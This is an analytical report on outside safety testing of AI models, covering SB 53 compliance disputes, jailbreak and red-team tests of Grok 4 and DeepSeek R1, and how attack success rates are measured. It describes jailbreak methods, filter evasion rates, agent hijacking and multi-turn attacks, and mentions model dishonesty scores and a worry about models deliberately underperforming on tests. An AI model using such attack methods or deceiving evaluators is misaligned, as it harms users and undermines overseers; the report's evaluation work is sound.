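The computing threshold may matter more than the developer's location. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. The developer of a similar model released today would probably not have to produce a report under SB 53, and would have only the lighter duties in the EU. DeepSeek, whose documentation arrived latest, could therefore publish it late again without breaking California's law.

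### Checking a developer against its own policy

SB 53 also makes a large developer's framework binding. An outsider can look for violations by comparing two published documents, without testing the model.

The watchdog AI Lab Watch did this in 2025, before the law took effect. It concluded that xAI had broken its own safety policy, published that August, by releasing the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, according to The Information. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, lists a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. The December framework requires a rate below 50%. If the August policy set the same limit, as the accusation suggests, the model exceeded it by more than 20 points.

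xAI argued in the card that the result raised no serious concerns, because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. This is a reasonable point about risk, but the limit in the December framework applies to "system deployment" and has no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The accusation is partly fair, since xAI published the score but didn't mention its limit in the card. Under SB 53, the same conduct could now lead to a penalty, though xAI could cite its December framework, which allows that the benefits of some types of release may outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark.

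The second dispute arose under the new law. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, another watchdog, claimed that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

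OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said these safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. It also said the model hadn't shown such autonomy in its tests.

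Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI conceded that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, so much depends on whether the system card changed OpenAI's framework or only explained it. The act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so good faith may not be a sufficient defence. If OpenAI honestly misread its own rules, that might reduce the penalty without excusing the breach.

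### Enforcement so far

No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026, but this doesn't mean California has cleared anyone. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The California Attorney General's office has been investigating xAI over a different matter, sexualised images produced by Grok. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is also building an AI oversight programme. The programme may give the office the technical staff it would need to investigate questions such as how much computing power went into Grok 4.20.

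In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to discourage states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called the federal approach "outrageous". He said in February that it was too soon to judge whether the act was working, and predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor.

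## Choosing which version to test: Grok 4

After checking the documents, an outsider still has to decide what to test, because one model name usually covers several products. "Grok 4" could mean the model's parameters on xAI's computers, the API for programmers, or the chatbot in xAI's apps. Musk unveiled the model in a livestream on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI changed the safeguards within days of the launch. Outsiders who tested Grok 4 that month reported results ranging from help with every harmful topic they tried to refusal of most direct requests.

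### The versions behind one name

A model's parameters, or weights, are the model on its own, without added safeguards. Testing them shows what the model learned to refuse in training and how much it can do when it doesn't refuse. Because xAI did not release Grok 4's weights, outsiders could test an unprotected version only if xAI supplied one.

The nearest substitute for the bare model is the API without a system prompt, which shows how the model behaves for a programmer who has given it no instructions. The developer's filters may still be running, however. By August, xAI had input filters on both the API and the consumer version. A tester who adds a system prompt learns how a business customer's product might behave, but the result depends on the prompt's wording.

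The consumer app shows what the public gets, including the developer's system prompt, filters and search tools. A tester can't switch these off, and Grok 4's consumer version doesn't accept a user's own system prompt.

The choice of version affects capability scores as well as refusals. On the virology test, which xAI ran without safeguards, Grok 4 scored 11 points higher in the consumer version than through the API. The model card doesn't explain the gap, but search tools in the consumer version may have helped.

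A system prompt can also make a model worse. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts on X. Willison guessed that two lines in its system prompt were to blame. One told Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and the other told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Willison added to his post an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt change, since other models can't be pushed into racism. If Bicking is right, the prompt exposed a weakness already in the model, and someone testing with a different prompt could have missed it.

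A tester therefore needs to record, for each request:

- the date and time;
- the product and the exact name of the model;
- the full system prompt, or the fact that there was none;
- the tools the model could use;
- whether the request opened a new conversation;
- the number of attempts, including those that failed;
- whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, if the tester can tell;
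- who or what scored the answer, and by what rule.

xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, so someone testing the app can save the prompt in use that day. None of the three outside tests of Grok 4 described below reports every item on the list.

### Plain requests on the first two days

An anonymous author on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, began testing Grok 4 the day after its launch and described the results in *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). On 10 and 11 July, the author asked the model for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, an illegal drug, extremist propaganda and suicide. It complied on every topic, though the author thought the nuclear answer had little practical use.

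The author avoided role-play, gradual escalation and other established jailbreak techniques. The most elaborate techniques used were a weak claim of educational purpose and an instruction to ignore irrelevant instructions. Some requests referred to their subject only indirectly, so calling the requests "plain" is a slight simplification.

Grok 4 shows users a summary of its reasoning, and in several cases the summary described the request as dangerous or illegal before the model answered it. This suggests that the model could recognise harmful requests but that its training had not taught it to refuse them.

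The post demonstrates a fault, but it can't be used to estimate how often the fault occurs. It doesn't give the number of attempts or mention any that failed, and it reports no check of the answers by a chemist or biologist. At least one request followed earlier messages in the same conversation, which can change how a model responds. The post also doesn't name the version, but the $30 price it mentions and a search of X in one reasoning summary suggest that the responses came from the consumer app.

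The post also mentions that the previous model, Grok 3, behaved much the same way under some conditions. Outsiders had no official figures for comparison because xAI had also released earlier versions without publishing safety tests, as Fortune (2025) noted. xAI later conceded in the Grok 4 model card that previous generations would help with serious crime.

### The same model with and without a system prompt

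The security firm SplxAI tested the effect of the system prompt directly. Its *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (14 July 2025) describes writing a system prompt for a finance chatbot and running more than 1,000 attack scenarios. The firm tested Grok 4 without a system prompt, with a basic one, and with a version that its own software had "hardened". It also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without a system prompt. Higher scores are better.

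| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, none | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78% | 18.04% | 0.00% |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74% | 98.81% | 86.18% |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60% | 100.00% | 98.20% |

The zeros for business alignment show a problem with testing the models without a system prompt. Neither model was told what business it was working for, so neither could stay within its role. Some of the security failures may have the same cause, since a model without a system prompt has few rules or secrets to protect. The missing prompt is a weaker excuse for the safety score, because a model shouldn't need special instructions to refuse to help build a bomb. GPT-4o also failed most of the safety tests, but Grok 4 failed almost all of them.

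The basic prompt raised the safety score by more than 98 points, and hardening added just over one. The perfect final score is partly a product of the method, because SplxAI's software finds the attacks that succeeded, rewrites the prompt and tests again until the model resists them. SplxAI, which sells the software, doesn't report a separate result on new attacks.

SplxAI doesn't disclose the scoring rules or the text of the basic prompt, so nobody else can repeat the test. It names Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among Grok 4's competitors but compares Grok 4 only with GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released more than a year earlier. These gaps make the exact scores unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a 98-point difference between two runs on the same model.

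### Direct requests and jailbreaks compared

Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports a smaller test through the API. The firm, which sells AI governance software, used three sets of 100 prompts, and people scored each answer as safe or unsafe. Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 90% of the jailbreak prompts, 11% of the harmful but straightforward requests (on subjects such as misinformation and bias) and 15% of the overtly malicious ones (on subjects such as violence and fraud).

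Holistic AI presents this as proof that Grok 4 "launched without a safety net". The jailbreak result supports that description, but the other two results don't, because the model handled at least 85% of direct requests safely. Those two results are also hard to reconcile with the title of the LessWrong post. The post's author may have chosen subjects on which Grok 4 was especially weak, or the claims of educational purpose may have mattered more than the author thought.

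Holistic AI doesn't publish its test prompts, the dates of its tests, or the system prompt, if it used one. With 100 prompts in each set, the difference between 11% and 15% could easily be chance, but the jump to 90% is too large for chance to explain.

Both firms blame Grok 4 for the antisemitic posts on X without establishing which version of Grok, or which system prompt, produced them.

### Setting the outside tests beside xAI's card

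xAI's card of 20 August gives a very different picture. With safeguards on, Grok 4 answered between 0% and 1% of the harmful requests, even with jailbreaks added. The table puts this result beside the outside ones.

| Tester | When | Version | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong author | 10–11 July | Probably the consumer app | A few, mostly direct | Complied on every topic |
| SplxAI | By 14 July | No system prompt | Over 1,000 attacks | Safety score 0.42% |
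| SplxAI | By 14 July | Basic system prompt | Over 1,000 attacks | Safety score 98.81% |
| Holistic AI | July, no exact date | API | 100 jailbreaks | 90% unsafe |
| Holistic AI | July, no exact date | API | 200 direct requests | 13% unsafe |
| xAI | Card of 20 August | API and consumer version, with safeguards | Thousands, with and without jailbreaks | 0–1% answered |

Some of the difference comes from timing. In an update on 15 July, the LessWrong author reported that xAI had added rudimentary keyword filters for chemical, biological and self-harm topics. The filters blocked certain requests but none of the methods in the post. The author spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further changes. In its later model card, xAI described its filters as "model-based", meaning that a model decides what to block instead of a list of words.

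The system prompt matters at least as much. In the card, xAI reports that adding its refusal policy to the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, because the model reasoned about the policy before replying. Adding a warning about jailbreaks to the same prompt greatly reduced successful attacks. The card gives no refusal figures without these instructions, so readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the prompt. SplxAI's scores suggest that most of it could. The card also doesn't make clear whether a business customer who writes a new system prompt keeps xAI's policy or replaces it.

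The two tests also used different requests. xAI built its test from requests "demonstrating clear intent" to commit a crime, which the model should refuse under xAI's policy. Someone who asks for a dangerous procedure and claims to be studying it has not shown such intent. A model could therefore refuse every request in xAI's test and still answer all of those in the LessWrong post.

There is also evidence that the new safeguards didn't work as well as the card suggests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the newsletter of the watchdog AI Lab Watch, reports that Grok 4 still answered a direct request about making a chemical weapon after xAI had published the card. The same request later failed, and brief testing suggested that a filter now caught certain words and that the model sometimes refused on its own. One successful request can't disprove an answer rate of 1%, but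 xAI's chemical weapons filter was supposed to stop this kind of request on every product, and timing can't explain the failure because the card was already out.

The same post argues that an average over a fixed set of jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. A user who finds one jailbreak that always works can keep using it, however many others fail. The post recommends that xAI hire or assign people to attack the safeguards and publish the results. The card doesn't report that anyone has done this.

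xAI's figures also turned out to cover less than the Grok 4 card claimed. The card describes requests in six languages. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, the company wrote that an error had limited its earlier tests to the English ones. When it tested Grok 4.1 in all six languages, the answer rate for plain requests was 5% or 7%, depending on whether the model reasoned before replying. xAI warns against comparing these figures with the old ones, but they show that the rates of 0–1% for Grok 4 can't be taken to hold outside English.

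### xAI's 2026 audit of Grok 4

In April 2026, xAI published a much worse result for Grok 4 in the model card for Grok 4.20. Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19% of chat scenarios and 16% of agent scenarios.

xAI obtained these figures with an automated audit, using an internal tool based on Petri 2.0, which Anthropic had published. People write short starting scenarios, and the tool develops them into detailed situations that put the model under pressure to behave badly. xAI then counts how often the bad behaviour appears.

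In the refusal test, the model receives a single message with clear harmful intent, taken from a fixed list. The audit instead gives harmful requests a setting and a history, which can make them look more reasonable. The refusal test counts answers to requests that the model should have refused, while the audit counts scenarios in which the model cooperated. Neither measures how often ordinary users obtain harmful help, because xAI chose the refusal test's requests and the audit's starting scenarios.

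Changes to Grok 4 between August and April are unlikely to explain the gap, because Grok 4.20 shows one too. According to the same card, Grok 4.20 working as a single agent answered 0% of plain harmful requests and at most 1% with jailbreaks. In the audit, it cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios. xAI reports both results for the version it released, so the testing method is the obvious explanation.

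The audit also shows the drawback of relying on the system prompt for safety. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4 cooperated in 16% of scenarios and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI calls the increase a side effect of training the new model to follow system prompts more closely. API customers write their own system prompts, so if a model relies on the prompt for safety, as Grok 4 did in SplxAI's test, its safety depends on what each customer writes.

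Other results for Grok 4.20 were mixed. Its dishonesty rate on a modified version of the MASK test was 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4. But it carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, up from 14%, and agent hijacking succeeded in 33% of the AgentDojo tests, up from 2%. xAI's claim in the card that its safety training can "greatly improve" resistance to attack is hard to reconcile with the AgentDojo result.

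xAI reported scores of 60% and 71% for Grok 4 on the virology test in August 2025, but gave its score as 55% in the 2026 Grok 4.20 card. In the 2025 cards, xAI said it had used only the text questions. It doesn't say so in the 2026 card, so it may have used a different set of questions. All three scores are far above the human experts' 22%, but a tester comparing a new model with Grok 4 could find an improvement or a decline depending on which Grok 4 score they used.

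### The dispute over refusals and catastrophic risk

Several commenters on the LessWrong post questioned whether its findings mattered. One asked readers not to confuse the causes of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) with "brand safety". The commenter argued that the danger from a system depends mainly on how capable it is. Any model can be made to say hideous things before its developer trains it to refuse, the commenter said, and that training doesn't affect whether a later version might take power from people. The commenter guessed that refusal training might be slightly harmful, since people who use AI systems to supervise other AI systems may need a model that never refuses.

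Another commenter granted that capability matters more but argued that Grok 4's willingness to help with nerve gas showed that xAI was negligent compared with other companies. A commenter replied that a company isn't negligent for ignoring "safety theater", meaning precautions that have no meaningful effect.

The August card gave xAI's critics a better argument. A later comment pointed out that xAI relies on safeguards to prevent biological and chemical misuse, and doesn't claim that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. The card supports this reading, since xAI calls biology the "area of highest concern" and judges the overall risk low "with these mitigations". The commenter concluded that if the safeguards don't work, xAI failed at a basic safety measure it had tried to take, and either didn't understand this or was lying.

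This reply answers the charge of safety theatre but doesn't refute the original point. Refusal tests give almost no evidence about whether a future model might escape human control, and a company could pass all of them and still be unprepared for that. But they do test the reason xAI gave for calling Grok 4 low-risk, and they provide some evidence of whether xAI can carry out its own safety plans. AI Lab Watch's post takes a similar position, treating misuse through an API as a relatively small problem, partly because people can use open-weight models instead. It mainly criticizes xAI's plans for loss of control and for protecting its weights from theft, though it also counts the failed safeguards against the company.

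The LessWrong author largely accepted the point about existential risk but worried more about self-harm, because vulnerable users could easily get instructions or encouragement. The sceptical commenter didn't see anyone being seriously harmed by the example in question and preferred a model that answered directly. Their disagreement about how to treat users in distress doesn't depend on anyone's view of catastrophic risk.

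Both sides agreed that capabilities matter most. At the July launch, xAI promoted Grok 4's benchmark scores but published no results from dangerous capability evaluations. The LessWrong author asked how anyone would know if a future Grok were deliberately underperforming on tests, when xAI kept such results to itself. When Dan Hendrycks said that xAI had run some dangerous capability evaluations, Samuel Marks asked which ones.

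The August card partly answers Marks's question by naming the tests and giving their scores, including 47% through the API on a test of finding errors in biology lab protocols, where human experts score 38%. It doesn't give the test dates, so it doesn't establish that xAI ran the tests before the launch. AI Lab Watch calls the biology and chemistry tests low-effort but adds that this hardly matters, since xAI concedes that Grok 4 has the capability and relies on the safeguards.

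The card only briefly included the best outside evidence on the question. According to AI Lab Watch's post, the card originally had a paragraph on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a version of Grok 4 without safeguards. The institute found a "plausible risk" that this version could help a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, as could other leading models. It also found Grok 4 weaker than human professionals at hacking. xAI removed the paragraph on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the card's date. It kept the reassuring claim that "third-party testing" had found the model's hacking abilities below professional level, but did not name the tester.

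The post doesn't explain the removal, and the institute's findings may not have changed. But the deleted paragraph is directly relevant to the LessWrong dispute, because it suggests that the safeguards were stopping a model with dangerous knowledge from sharing it.

### Third-party testing in later Grok cards

The Grok 4.1 card of November 2025 doesn't mention outside testers but, unlike the Grok 4 card, it reports how often xAI's input filters failed. The filters missed 3% of requests for restricted biology and none of those for restricted chemistry. When xAI added text intended to get past the filters, they missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests. These figures are useful to anyone testing the app because they show that the model can still refuse a request that passes the filter.

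xAI did not publish the findings of Grok 4.20's unnamed outside evaluators. Those findings would have been especially useful because xAI's own two methods gave very different results. But the evaluators had only an early version of the model, so their findings might not have applied to the version xAI released.

The question of which version to test came up again with Grok 4.5. Axios reported that SpaceXAI was pitching it more as a tool for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot, and the company planned to add it to its consumer apps only later. Someone testing the Grok app in July 2026 would therefore not have been testing the company's newest model. In its card for Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI reports that the model complied with 1.1% of harmful requests and 0.73% of harmful requests that used jailbreaks. The card describes no outside safety testers.

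SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an "unrestricted configuration" of Grok 4.6 to test its hacking abilities. The card says the evaluators "corroborated" the company's own results but doesn't name them or give their scores. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, ran one refusal test on radiological and nuclear subjects, and Grok 4.6 responded correctly in 97.9% of cases. SpaceXAI had published the same figure for Grok 4.5 without crediting an outside tester.

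The company is much more open about who tests its model's usefulness. It thanks 14 evaluation partners by name in the Grok 4.6 card, and most of the results credited to them concern coding, office work and engineering. It is unclear whether mentioning unnamed evaluators satisfies SB 53's rule on disclosing third-party involvement.

The Grok 4.6 card also shows how much the results depend on the choice of jailbreaks. Compliance on the company's standard set fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, while compliance on StrongREJECT, a public set, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. SpaceXAI says the runtime filters operate only on "some deployment surfaces" but doesn't list them, so a tester can't assume a result from one product applies to another.

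The most detailed outside safety test of a Grok model that SpaceXAI has publicised came after the model's release. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes tests of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio, a biology software company, published on 1 September. LatchBio combined routine biology tasks with 46 hazardous ones that looked like ordinary research, with the danger hidden in attached data or mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. According to SpaceXAI, it was the only model tested to exceed 50% on both measures.

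SpaceXAI has an obvious reason to publicise a test that its model won, but LatchBio's full methods and scores are public, so anyone can check the company's account. Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about four in ten of the disguised tasks. It had refused 100% of the dangerous biology requests in SpaceXAI's own test, where requests were written as questions.

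## Measuring refusal of harmful requests: DeepSeek R1

Holistic AI kept its Grok 4 requests private, so nobody else can repeat its refusal test. Researchers at Cisco, which sells network and security products, and at the University of Pennsylvania avoided this problem by drawing their requests for DeepSeek R1 from a public set. They tested the model in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released it without reporting any safety tests. They found a way to get it to answer all 50 of their harmful requests, a 100% attack success rate. Cisco and some of the press then drew conclusions that a test of 50 requests can't support.

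### From a list of requests to a percentage

The requests came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 510 "behaviors" that a model shouldn't carry out. Of the 400 that use only text, 200 are self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with background information, such as a profile of a person to mislead. The other 110 include an image. The researchers wrote the behaviors by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies, and removed or changed any that many people might ask for innocent reasons.

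The tester turns each behaviour into one or more messages to the model. The simplest method is to send the request as written. An automated attack uses a program that rewrites the request to get past the model's training, and many of these programs read the reply and try again. The tester has to set a limit on attempts, computing time or money. According to Futurism, Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security firm Adversa AI, told WIRED that every model can be broken with enough effort. If he is right, an attack's success rate means little unless the tester also states how much effort went into it.

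A judge then decides whether each attack succeeded. Under HarmBench's rule, an attack succeeds if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so a malicious program that doesn't run still counts. Because the rule separates a model's willingness from its skill, a high score doesn't show that the answers would work. Copyright requests have a stricter rule, which requires the answer to contain the protected text.

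Mazeika and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 model extra training to act as the judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that it agrees with human ratings about as well as GPT-4 does. Testers often have people check some of the judge's decisions too.

The result is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful attack ÷ requests tried

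This version of the attack success rate counts each request once, however many attacks a program tries. If the program fails 19 times and succeeds on the twentieth, the tester records one success and no failures. Other testers send each request only once and count the harmful answers, and they also call the result an attack success rate.

### What moves the rate

The number of attempts can affect the measured success rate more than the model does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works only 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The paper uses 392 because an earlier study had given one attack method that many attempts per request and a rival method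 only one. That study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively, and concluded that the first method was better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried 160 supposedly harmful requests on a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. The researchers who wrote the requests had reported a 31% success rate with one attempt each. When Chouldechova's team sent each request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, the success rate was 83%. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

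Longer conversations can have a similar effect. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models, whose weights are not public. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks over several messages succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, and the models' ranking changed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell, however.

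The judge's mistakes also affect the measured rate, and an overall accuracy figure can hide them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe models that each give in to exactly half of all attacks. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both measures success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, which makes the second look much worse. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

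Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that found such errors. Two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Attack programs can also cause such errors. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that one program sometimes rewrote a harmful request into a nearly harmless one, and the judge still gave the answer a high harm score.

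Some test requests may not be harmful. In the 160-request set, ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, and they considered seven borderline and two harmless. HarmBench tried to exclude such requests, which is a good reason to use its set.

The choice of comparison models affects how bad a model's attack success rate looks, though not the rate itself. In Cisco's results, a 90% rate would look high beside that of OpenAI's o1-preview but unremarkable beside that of Meta's Llama 3.1.

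### The Cisco test

Cisco's team drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours at random and ran its own automated attack on each. It set the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, to 0 so the results would be repeatable. Software detected refusals, and people checked the successful jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, dates the report to a Friday, which was 31 January.

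The table gives the rate for each model. The counts and intervals are calculated from the published percentages, assuming every model faced all 50 requests.

| Model | Developer | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 of 50 | 64% | 49–77% |
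| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15–40% |

News reports give different figures for Claude. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26%, the same as o1-preview, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* supports the higher figure, because it puts o1 at 26% and all the remaining models between 36% and 96%.

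ITPro probably made the error by taking Claude's average for the categories other than cybercrime as its overall rate. It reports that attacks on Claude succeeded for 87.5% of cybercrime requests and for an average of 26.24% in the other categories. Seven of eight cybercrime requests would give 87.5%, and 11 of the other 42 would give 26.2%, for a total of 18 of 50, or 36%.

Each interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the result, allowing for chance in which 50 requests were drawn. R1's true rate across all such requests could be as low as 93%. The interval for o1-preview ends at 40%, so chance can't explain the gap between the two models. R1 also did worse than GPT-4o, with a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that equally vulnerable models would show a gap at least this large about once in 100 tests.

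The results for R1 and Llama 3.1 differ by only two requests. If the two models were equally vulnerable and two of the 100 attacks on them failed, the chance that both failures would involve the same model would be 49 in 99, a p-value of about 0.5. The test therefore distinguishes R1 from o1-preview but not from Llama, the weakest American model. Cisco's statement that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models" is true of o1-preview and Claude but misleading about Llama, as one reader pointed out in the comments under Cisco's post.

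A larger sample could have settled cheaply whether the models' rates differed. If the rates of 100% and 96% had held over 150 requests per model, the p-value would have been about 0.03. At the same cost per request, testing all 400 requests would have cost less than $400.

Cisco's post doesn't give the number of attempts per request, list the 50 requests, or specify which copy of R1 and what system prompt the team used. A larger sample wouldn't make up for these omissions. Readers asked for the model's size and a procedure they could repeat, but the post provides neither.

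The scoring rule is also unclear. Cisco counted a request as a success if R1 gave an "affirmative answer". A quarter of HarmBench's text behaviours ask for copyrighted material, and HarmBench counts these as successes only if the model produces the protected text itself. Cisco doesn't say whether it applied that rule. It says its 50 requests covered six categories of harm, but HarmBench has seven. If copyright was the missing category, Cisco probably didn't draw the requests at random from all 400 behaviours, because a random draw of 50 would almost certainly include some copyright requests.

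ITPro also misunderstood the temperature setting, writing that it made the models follow their safeguards as strictly as possible. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature for Llama 2, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. Cisco's setting made the test repeatable, but there is little reason to think it made the models safer.

### Did cheap training make R1 weak?

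Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results; chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps before answering; and distillation, which trains one model on another's output.

The test can't support this suggestion because its six models differ in size, training data and the amount of safety work as well as in training methods, and the closed models may also have filters around them. Cisco's results also fit the suggestion poorly. The test included two reasoning models, R1 and o1-preview, and o1-preview resisted more attacks than any other model. Llama 3.1, which Cisco doesn't count as a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1.

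Comparing R1 with V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, would be more informative. Two research groups made such comparisons and reached opposite results. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 34.94% of the time against R1 and 39.14% against its non-reasoning version, averaged over 35 kinds of attack. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is "substantially less safe" than V3. It adds that R1's harmful answers are unsurprising because the model lacked extensive safety training.

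Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because DeepSeek changed several things when it turned V3 into R1. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model is a cleaner test. When Cisco did this in 2026 with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks over several messages was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on. That result is for one model from another company, but it shows that reasoning doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals.

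DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, gave WIRED a different explanation, pointing to a lack of effort instead of the training methods. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes him as saying that building the model may have been cheaper, but "the investment has perhaps not gone into" safety and security. A reader commenting on Cisco's post had also argued that DeepSeek had probably put little emphasis on safety and that "compromised" was the wrong word.

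The more plausible explanation is that DeepSeek did too little safety work, which fits the account in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and the lack of safety tests in DeepSeek's first paper. But Cisco's test doesn't establish this either. DeepSeek did train R1 for harmlessness, and nobody outside the company knows how much effort it put into that.

### Other early tests of R1

Several groups tested R1 in the first weeks after its release, but few published enough detail to judge their results. Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) found R1 "11x more likely to create harmful output" than OpenAI's o1. The firm doesn't give the number of requests, and a ratio of 11 could mean harmful output rates of 11% and 1%, or of 88% and 8%. According to Fortune (2025), KELA, a cybercrime monitoring firm, called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT and supported this with examples instead of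 counts.

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) used software to write 1,260 unsafe requests, three for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12%), while a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). R1 did worst on financial and property crime. Requests in technical language or framed as role-play were the most likely to get unsafe answers.

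The 12% result doesn't contradict Cisco's 100%, because the two teams measured different things. Arrieta and colleagues sent each request once and didn't search for a version of it that worked. They also tested a smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, because their computers couldn't run the full R1, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, whose full name Murphy and colleagues give as R1-Distill-Llama-70B, is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, so its refusals may owe as much to Meta as to DeepSeek.

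The comparison with o3-mini has a flaw that Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's service blocked 565 of the 1,260 requests, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. The test therefore compared R1 alone with o3-mini behind a filter. For the filter to explain the whole gap between them, o3-mini would have had to answer 136 of the blocked requests unsafely, or 24%. It answered 2.2% of the requests that got through unsafely. The blocked requests may have been more dangerous than the others, but the filter is unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI had given the team early access to o3-mini under its safety testing programme.

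Their figures also include a real example of a judge whose errors differ between models. The judge, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, labelled 161 of R1's answers unsafe, and people confirmed 148 of them. It labelled 20 of o3-mini's answers unsafe, but people confirmed only 13. About 8% of its unsafe labels were wrong for R1, compared with 35% for o3-mini. Nobody checked the answers that GPT-3.5 had labelled safe, so the true number of unsafe answers could be higher for both models. The team also acknowledges that people from another culture might have scored some answers differently, such as those on civilian gun use.

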